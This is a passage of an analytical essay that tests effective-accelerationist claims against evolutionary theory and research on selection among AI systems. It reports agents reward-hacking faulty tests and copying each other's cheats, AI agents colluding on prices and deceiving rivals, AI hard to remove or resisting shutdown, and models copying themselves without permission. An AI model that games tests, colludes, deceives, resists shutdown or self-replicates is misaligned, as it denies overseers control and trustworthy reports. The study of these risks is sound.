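A replicator can copy itself faster than another and still have less power. A gut bacterium can divide every 20 minutes, while a human generation takes 25 years or more, and the world's bacteria together weigh roughly a thousand times as much as its humans. The smallpox virus also copied itself far faster than people do, but a vaccination campaign wiped it out in the wild in the 1970s. Jezos and bayeslord need cases like this, in which intelligence gave a slow replicator power over a fast one. But humans have not defeated microbes in general. Microbes are still everywhere, and people depend on soil bacteria to grow food.

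### The replicator equation

The standard equation for selection has no term for power, intelligence or worth:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the fraction of the population of type i, f_i is that type's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. A type becomes more common if its fitness is above the average and rarer if it is below.

Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives this by assuming that each type grows at a rate equal to its fitness times its present numbers. The whole population then grows at the average rate f̄, so a type's share grows only by the amount its own rate exceeds f̄.

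Suppose type A has a constant fitness of 1.1 and type B has a constant fitness of 1.0. If x is A's share of the population, the average fitness is 1 + 0.1x and the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x(1 − x), which is a case of the two-type formula in *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018). The ratio of A to B grows as exp(0.1t). For A to go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln(9,801) / 0.1, or about 92 units of time.

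The result depends only on the difference between the two fitnesses. Fitness here is a net growth rate, births minus deaths, so it can be negative. If A's fitness is −0.1 and B's is −0.2, A again goes from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population in 92 units, but both are dying out, and by then the population has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size.

### Fisher's theorem

Jezos and bayeslord base their case for competition on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they take to mean that average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. They are right in the example with fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0. Average fitness rises from 1.001 to 1.099, and at every moment the rate of increase equals the variance, 0.01x(1 − x). The average rises about 25 times faster when the two types are equally common than it does at the start. It then slows down as B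 disappears and leaves nothing to select, so the *Notes* are right that selection depends on variety.

The example works because the fitnesses are fixed. In general, as Baez shows, the change in average fitness has two parts:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ x_i (df_i/dt)

The variance, Var(f), is the effect of fitter types becoming more common, and it is never negative. The sum is the effect of changes in the fitness of the types themselves, which may happen because the climate has changed or because the population now contains a different mix of types. The sum can be positive or negative, and is zero only in special cases.

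In species that reproduce sexually, the variance that counts is additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that one can predict by adding up a separate effect for each gene. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Where malaria is common, selection can settle at a point where the gene's benefits and harms balance. People there still differ a great deal in fitness, but the additive variance from this gene is zero because an extra copy, on average, neither helps nor harms. Selection on the gene then raises fitness no further, however large the total variance is.

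Fisher compared his theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, but for about forty years hardly anyone understood the theorem. Most readers thought it described the total change in average fitness, and concluded that it held only under very special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher meant only the part of the change that comes from natural selection, which equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This narrower claim is true in general. Fisher counted everything else as a change in the environment, including crowding, other species and even interactions between genes. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* restates the theorem in terms of the change in average fitness that shifts in gene frequencies would cause if each gene's average effect stayed the same.

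But the effects do not stay the same. As Price puts it, selection at every moment improves a species for the conditions "that existed an instant earlier". Because the standard keeps moving, he thought average fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise. Fisher knew that it could not rise for ever, since a species whose growth rate stayed well above zero would soon overrun the Earth. Ten pages after the theorem, he gave an equation for the total change, which Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, revisits:

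dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is average fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which a deteriorating environment lowers fitness, and C is a constant that sets how strongly crowding limits growth. If W and D are equal, M settles at zero no matter how large W is, so even strong selection may only offset the environment's deterioration.

Price concluded that the theorem was correct but less important than Fisher believed. Grafen thinks it matters more than that, because Darwin's argument that selection is an improving process can only be made precise by separating the contribution of selection from everything else. He adds that critics of Fisher's method have not offered an alternative. This is a reasonable defence of Fisher, but it doesn't help Jezos and bayeslord, who need a forecast of how well a whole society will do. Baez proves a different result that comes closer to what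 they want. He writes that variety may not bring progress, "but it does cause change". On a suitable measure of distance, the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the population's mix of types changes.

Mutation can also stop the fittest type from winning. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, explains an effect called "survival of the flattest". Imagine a map on which each point is a possible genome and the height of the ground is its fitness. Mutants born on a tall, narrow peak mostly land in the low ground around it, while mutants born on a broad hill mostly land somewhere else on the hill. For a map with two dimensions, Harris's formula for the long-run growth factor per generation is:

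λ = 2f_max / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

Here f_max is the height of the peak and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width. A peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 1) gives a growth factor of about 3.8. A hill of height 5 that is ten times as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 0.01) gives about 4.5. The population on the hill therefore outgrows the one on the peak, although its fittest members are only half as fit. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. Harris finds that, without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise among AI systems that design their own successors either.

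### How selection can leave everyone worse off

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Now suppose that a large population plays this game in random pairs, that children inherit their parents' strategy, and that fitness equals the average payoff. When a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 3x on average and a defector gets 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The defector gets 1 + x more, which is positive for every x, so defectors always spread. The population's average payoff is 1 + 3x − x², which falls from 3 to 1 as cooperators disappear.

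| Share who cooperate | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Fisher's theorem, read correctly, holds throughout. When half the population cooperates, the variance in fitness is about 0.56, which by itself would raise average fitness at that rate. But as defectors spread, everyone meets fewer cooperators, which lowers the average at a rate of about 1.31. Average fitness therefore falls at a rate of 0.75 per unit of time. Selection favours those who do better than their rivals, and that need not improve the population as a whole.

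Something similar happens with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Several φ6 viruses can compete inside one bacterial cell. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes an experiment in which one strain behaved like a defector. When rare, it was fitter than the resident viruses, but average fitness fell once it had taken over.

In other cases, average fitness rises before it falls. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, model a type that does best when it is rare. For illustration, suppose type A has a fitness of 10 − 4p, where p is A's share of the population, and type B always has a fitness of 8. A spreads until it makes up half the population, when both types have a fitness of 8. As A spreads, the average climbs from 8 to 8.25, then drops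 back to 8, where it was before A arrived.

Competition between types can also be good for a population. Svensson and Connallon show that if two equally productive types live on completely different resources, a population with both can be twice as large as a population of either alone. This supports Jezos and bayeslord's enthusiasm for variety.

Cooperation can survive too. Suppose the same two players may meet again, and some players cooperate at first and then copy their partner's last move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a population of such players can keep defectors out if the chance of another round is always more than one half. Kinship and reputation can also protect cooperation.

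Competition between groups, which Jezos and bayeslord emphasise, can also favour cooperation. Within a group, defectors do better than cooperators, but groups of cooperators grow faster than groups of defectors. In a simple model, cooperation spreads if its benefit divided by its cost is greater than 1 + n/m, where n is the largest size a group can reach and m is the number of groups. If there are 100 groups of up to 10 members, a ratio just above 1.1 is enough. If there are 10 groups of up to 1,000 members, the ratio has to be more than 101. Group selection is therefore less likely to favour cooperation when groups are few and very large. Whether races between firms are more like the prisoner's dilemma or the cases where selection favours cooperation depends on the rules the firms compete under.

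### Whether evolution has a direction

An accelerationist can reply that all these examples are too short-term, and that over longer periods evolution seems to have moved toward more complex life and larger brains. For more than a billion years, the most complex living things on Earth were single cells without a nucleus. Cells with nuclei came later, then animals, then animals with brains. Over the last three million years or so, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size.

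The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould agreed that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but he denied that this was a general trend in evolution. He compared the increase to a drunkard staggering at random between a bar's wall and the gutter. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter because the wall stops him from going the other way. Life likewise started near the lowest complexity possible for a living thing, so it could only spread upwards.

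This can produce a large rise without any upward push. Suppose a million lineages start with a complexity of zero, and at each step each lineage gains or loses one unit with equal probability, except that none can go below zero. After 10,000 steps their average complexity will be about 80 and the highest will be around 500, but the most common values will still be close to zero. Gould thought the complexity of life was distributed this way, since most organisms are still bacteria.

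Biologists can test his explanation by looking at lineages that start well above the minimum. If he is right, these should lose complexity about as often as they gain it. Daniel McShea, who developed several such tests, found no general tendency towards greater complexity in the backbones of mammals. Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills found one in crustaceans, whose limbs became more specialised in many separate lineages. The answer may therefore differ between groups of organisms.

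Richard Dawkins objected that Gould was looking at the wrong kind of progress. Dawkins was more interested in how well organisms become adapted to their way of life. Predators and prey can push each other towards sharper eyes and faster legs for millions of years, so the change has a consistent direction, unlike a random walk. But such an arms race need not leave either side better off. If cheetahs and gazelles both get faster, the cheetahs may catch no more gazelles than before, and both species have to put more resources into speed.

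Gould thought that if the history of life started again, probably nothing like humans would appear, but Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thought something like them probably would. He argued from convergence, the repeated evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, and crows, dolphins and apes separately became highly intelligent. The repeated evolution of intelligence is good evidence that it helps organisms survive and reproduce in a fair range of circumstances. It is weaker evidence that selection favours intelligence in general, because most lineages have survived without much of it.

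Cooperation may partly explain the growth of complexity. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* argues that evolution has no tendency towards ever greater complexity without cooperation, because new levels of organisation appear when competitors start to work together. Genes cooperate in genomes, and cells cooperate in bodies. If this is right, the history of life is an awkward precedent for a movement that wants open competition with little central control. An animal can grow large and clever only if it keeps its cells from competing freely, and it gets cancer when that control fails.

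## Whether natural selection applies to AI systems

Jezos and bayeslord's forecast that selection will favour AI assumes that AI systems undergo selection. The theory of natural selection is not limited to living things. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Researchers now disagree about how far selection acts on AI and which traits it would spread.

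### The conditions for selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some variants must be copied more than others. AI models and the firms that make them meet these conditions to some degree. So do AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision.

| | Models | Agents | Firms |
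|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Different training and abilities | Different instructions, tools and memories | Different products and working habits |
| Inheritance | Developers copy models exactly, or reuse data and code in new ones | Agents reuse notes, instructions and each other's work | Firms keep their routines and imitate rivals |
| Differences in copying | People run more copies of popular models | Users duplicate the set-ups that work | Profitable firms expand and others close |

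These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists car designs, languages and musical genres among the things that meet them, and also gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for better browsers, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Selection made browsers better at showing web pages, but it didn't give them a will to survive. Predicting its effect on AI requires knowing which traits get a system copied.

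### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His argument has four steps:

- AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions.
- Competition between companies and between countries will largely determine which systems spread, whatever individual developers want.
- The systems that spread best will be selfish.
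- Selfish systems that are more intelligent than people could take control of the future from them.

Hendrycks expects companies to hand more and more decisions to AI because it will be cheaper and faster than their staff. A company that insists on checking everything will lose business to one that doesn't. He thinks developers with scruples will lose in the same way. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, plus a few profitable illegal things, so other companies will copy the rival.

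Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI that deceives people, because users keep a system that appears useful even if it isn't. He also expects it to favour AI that seeks power, because a system with more money and computing power can achieve more for its owner. And people will more often switch off an AI that is simple to switch off than one whose shutdown would disrupt daily operations.

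Kinship and repeated interaction can sustain cooperation among animals and people, but Hendrycks doubts they would protect people from advanced AI, which might eventually need nothing from humans.

His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Modern language models learn from enormous amounts of text and pick up abilities their makers did not plan. This shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance. It is weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish systems, because customers also have reasons to drop an AI that lies to them.

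Hendrycks and the founders of e/acc make much the same forecast. He writes in one table that AI agents "improve fitness to use more free energy", which resembles the language of the *Notes*. But unlike them, he wants people to weaken natural selection by designing AI with better motives and building institutions that reward cooperation. He is alarmed that some leading technologists regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, and thinks that many of them confuse evolution with progress. He thinks unchecked selection would be bad for the AI systems too, since it could trap them in endless arms races.

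### The comparison with dog breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of "natural selection" to show that it applies to AI, then switches to a narrower one, blind selection, where nobody is choosing, to predict selfishness.

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position, because people decide which models to build, copy and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and GPT-5, and will try to weed out those that show signs of selfishness.

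A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because developers borrow ideas from each other and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Selection usually builds an instinct by adding up many small changes within a lineage, which is harder when lineages keep mixing and starting again.

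Competition could still force breeders to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers. The costly settlements Pan Am paid over security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulators also made both industries safer. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because engineers do not understand its inner workings well. But they point out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes. Some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous, which is a reason for care but does not suggest that breeding something without understanding it makes it selfish.

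Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argues that people under competitive pressure have less choice than they seem to. If a company picks whichever AI keeps it in business, he counts that as natural selection, even though a human made the decision. He adds that once people depend on a system, it may be too late to breed out its bad traits.

Boudry and Friederich are right that selection alone does not imply selfishness. How reassuring this is depends on what AI's breeders reward and how much they can see. The scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think breeders will see too little. Their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI (AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry matches these to domesticated and feral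 AI and argues that current development methods still fit the breeder scenario.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders have to judge a complex AI by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses. A company that tests it 10,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then use the model ten million times a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day.

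### When AI does the choosing

Breeding also protects people only as long as people are the ones doing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In June, the company warned that AI may soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

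People at Anthropic still decide which model to copy, even if AI writes the code. But human control can shrink gradually. Developers already use AI to grade the answers that new models learn from. An agent may also choose which model should handle part of a job. If people approve the results without looking closely, AI systems will do much of the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich reply that this would still not be blind selection, because a highly intelligent AI would plan its successors. They see no reason why it would submit to a "bumbling process" of trial and error. They may be right, but dogs are friendly to people because their breeders wanted friendly dogs. Foresight alone would not have ensured this, since people who breed fighting dogs have foresight too. If AI systems choose their successors for reasons of their own, the comparison with dogs is no longer very reassuring.

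Boudry and Friederich's point about deception is stronger. An AI that hides its selfish aims from its breeders must already have them, so the advantage of hiding them can't explain where they came from. They acknowledge that such aims could also arise without selection, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal and an AI might therefore resist removal. They set that argument aside because it doesn't depend on evolution.

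### A useful model and one that is hard to remove

Suppose businesses use two AI models. Model A is very useful, and every month businesses install 30 more copies and delete 20 for each 100 in use. Model B is less useful, so they install only 25 more per 100. But B handles their payroll, passwords and customer records in a way that makes it hard to replace, so they delete only 5.

If copies of A increase by 10 per cent a month and copies of B by 20 per cent, B will overtake A in about four and a half years, even if it starts with only 1 per cent of the copies. The replicator equation gives the same result whether people want a model or can't get rid of it. B can overtake A without any desire to survive, and without its makers having planned it. Hendrycks's argument works well in this case.

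Suppose reviewers warn buyers about B, and new installations fall from 25 to 10 for each 100 copies. B now grows by only 5 per cent a month, so its share of the market falls. This is the kind of selection that Boudry and Friederich expect, and it works if buyers learn about the problem and care about it. But a buyer comparing monthly prices may not ask how hard it will be to remove the model in three years.

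Even after the warning, the number of copies of B keeps rising, and it starts to fall only when businesses install fewer than 5 new copies for each 100 in use. If businesses stopped installing both models, half the copies of A would disappear in about three months and half the copies of B in more than a year. Human choice is therefore more effective before people install a system than afterwards, as Hendrycks warned.

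### Cheating that spreads between agents

People can also select for the wrong trait by accident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most running the same OpenAI model. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if, for example, it wrote code that gave the wrong answer only for the input in the faulty test.

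Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

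Some agents cheated without seeing anyone else's work. When Vaid told 68 single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

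Vaid left the agents' models unchanged in these experiments, so a method of solving the problem spread rather than a model. This comes close to meeting Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because the agents' solutions differed, agents imitated what they saw, and they copied cheats more readily when the system had accepted them. The people who set up the acceptance check wanted correct code, but the check accepted any code that passed the tests.

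The results also support Boudry and Friederich by suggesting that developers' choices matter. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always persist. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. All the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to other work.

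Ideas can spread between agents in a similar way. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that some ideas, once adopted by an agent, led it to pass them on. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

### AI that copies itself

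An AI that could copy itself without permission would be closer to a feral animal than to a domesticated one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the skills this would take. The models' success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the improvements came in simplified environments.

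In October 2026, Anthropic gave a more urgent warning that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly but thinks they would be hard to stop because there would be no central place to switch them off. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests, which removed some security measures. Reuters also reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, struggled to finish it.

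Size is a serious obstacle to self-replication for the most capable models. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data around a company's network would probably attract attention. Small models avoid this problem but have less of the skill needed to replicate.

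Researchers disagree about whether AI has tried to copy itself spontaneously. AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts, but Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. An AI that can copy itself when nobody has forbidden it is less worrying than one that does so against people's wishes, though Müller and colleagues also cite a case of unauthorised copying.

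A feral AI would evolve by natural selection only if its copies differed in ways that they passed on and that affected their survival. Most computer viruses make copies that don't vary, so selection has little effect on them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure when a system gets close to meeting these conditions, because the line between AI whose reproduction people control (the "breeder" case) and AI that reproduces without that control (the "ecosystem" case) is otherwise hard to enforce.

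If AI did cross that line, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous. But it might not be very intelligent. On cheap household devices such as ovens, selection could favour a small program that uses little memory and escapes notice over a more intelligent one that needs a data centre. The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* evolved to become simpler, and an AI on such devices might also do better that way.

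### Losing influence without a hostile AI

People could also lose control even if every AI system remained obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Governments need taxes, which come largely from people's work.

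AI could make firms and governments less dependent on people, even if each firm's AI does exactly what its owners ask. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. As wages shrink, firms have less reason to make what households want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

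Kulveit and colleagues think people might still grow richer for a time. If the economy grew tenfold while the share of spending that people control fell from 60 to 12 per cent, people could buy twice as much as before but would have only a fifth of their former share of economic influence. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford the basics.

This is selection among what Jezos and bayeslord call meta-organisms, and it casts doubt on their claim that capitalism sends resources to groups that are useful to civilisation. Markets reward firms for being useful to whoever has money to spend. Those buyers have mostly been people, but they need not always be.

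Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how well people can defend their position. Households could own shares in AI companies, and voters could tax those companies while voters still have power. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A public backlash could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues think such a backlash would be hard to organise, because AI could give governments more influence over what people believe.

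Two other evolutionary biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, suggest that humans and AI might become so dependent on each other that selection would treat them as one individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. Such a merger resembles the symbiosis Verdon hopes for, but the partners need not remain equal. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own.

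## Competition or central control: which finds better outcomes

Hendrycks fears the same competition that Jezos and bayeslord want to protect. According to premise 3, competition finds capable systems better than central control does. Economists have good reasons to believe something like this, but a process that is excellent at finding what it rewards can still reward the wrong thing.

### What a planner can't know

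The objection about corrupt leaders is the easiest to defend of those Jezos and bayeslord raise against central control in the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Customers of a company with dishonest managers can switch to an honest competitor, but citizens dealing with a corrupt ministry have no other ministry to use.

Their argument that planners know too little goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that "Hayek's Knowledge Problem overwhelms any centralized economic system". Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, describes the manifesto as a statement of religious faith in technology.

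Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy runs on is never all in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just come free. Such facts change daily, and the statistics that reach a central office omit them because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions, but that he then needs some way to learn what is happening elsewhere.

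Prices allocate scarce goods without central control. Suppose a tin mine closes and the price of tin rises by a fifth. Manufacturers now have a reason to use less tin, even if they have never heard of the mine. Those who can easily switch to another metal do so, and the rest pay more. Tin goes to the people who find it hardest to replace, without anyone having to identify them.

Hayek's argument is a powerful one against planning an economy in detail, but it supports less than the founders of e/acc want. He allowed that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he thought choosing them was itself a problem. The difficulty he described applies to an official who decides how many chips each company needs. Officials need much less local knowledge to require that companies test whether their models help people make viruses, and they can leave the companies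 to work out how to pass.

Hayek also wanted markets to operate within general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours were compatible with competition. He accepted that prices fail when a factory's smoke harms people who neither own the factory nor buy from it. Jezos and bayeslord object to "over-regulating" technology, which leaves room for some regulation, but they don't explain which rules a market needs.

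Effective accelerationists argue that society is too chaotic for anyone to foresee the effects of a regulation, but the same would then be true of the effects of racing ahead with AI. They reply that an adaptive system corrects its mistakes as it goes, which is a good answer as long as the system survives them.

### Whether rival AI systems would keep one another in check

Accelerationists apply the same preference for many centres of power to AI itself. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that he wanted an "adversarial equilibrium". The idea is that if many people and companies have powerful AI, no single system can dominate, because the others will resist it.

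Some safety researchers, including davidad, now believe something similar. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he has given up on the whole world agreeing to use AI safely. He expects rogue AI, but also large numbers of aligned AI systems that could use mathematical proofs to establish trust and form a coalition against the rogue ones. His version relies on most of the systems being aligned, while Verdon's relies more on rivalry between them.

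Either way, the systems have to be roughly equal in strength, and there have to be enough independent ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that there may be only one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of one to three models. He counts this as about ten minds. Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between competition and central planning, and an economy run by ten minds would be close to a monopoly.

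Independence among overseers matters because copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Suppose each overseer has a 50% chance of noticing a certain kind of sabotage. Ten independent overseers will all miss it about once in a thousand times, but ten copies of one model will all miss it half the time if they all notice the same things.

The rivals also have to detect bad behaviour and prefer exposing it to joining in. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied this in a simulation where AI agents ran competing vending machines for a year. Each agent started with $500 and instructions to run its business profitably, which neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers examined 2,583 emails between agents using 13 leading models and classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning they contained a false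 claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion.

About a fifth of the misaligned emails involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro to align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Bad behaviour also spread between rivals. The odds of an email being misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent the sender a misaligned email. Detection was imperfect too, as 69 emails looked innocent but the sender's logged reasoning showed deliberate misrepresentation.

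Other results from the simulation favour the accelerationists. Most emails were harmless, misaligned ones became less common over the year, and many of the false claims may have been honest mistakes. Li and colleagues found no evidence that stronger models took particular advantage of weaker ones. They also cite work in which price-fixing between AI agents weakened when the agents differed, which favours variety. But all the models came from the same few years of development, so the simulation can't show how well ten of them would restrain a far more capable system.

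### Moloch

Competition between AI systems can go badly even if no single system wins. The best-known statement of this worry is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses "Moloch" for situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and produces a result that nobody wants. He takes the name, that of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

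In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, they all earn nothing again.

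The general form is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. People compete for one thing, such as profit, and someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Competitors have to do the same or lose. Eventually no one has an advantage, and the thing they all gave up is gone.

Alexander thinks capitalism has done so well because a company usually has to please its customers and attract workers to make money. He worries that a company can sometimes make more money by harming them. A coffee grower who finds a cheap pesticide that slowly poisons customers will gain from using it until the customers or the government find out. Alexander expects technology to create more such opportunities. But he also recognises that giving one authority the power to stop all harmful competition risks tyranny, and he offers no easy way to choose between the two dangers.

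Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the trap weakens if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. To test this, suppose each fish farmer gives the other farmers' losses a twentieth of the weight he gives his own. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total. He counts their losses as about $50, so he still switches it off. On a lake with 10,000 farms and the same costs, he would count them as about $500 and leave the filter on. A little concern for others can therefore solve some of these problems, but it is less reliable where competitors who care less earn more and buy the others out.

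### A race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower ability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

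A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ and e both equal 1 and neither of two teams knows its own ability or its rival's, a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. If both choose full safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a payoff of 0.50. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its payoff to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its safety too.

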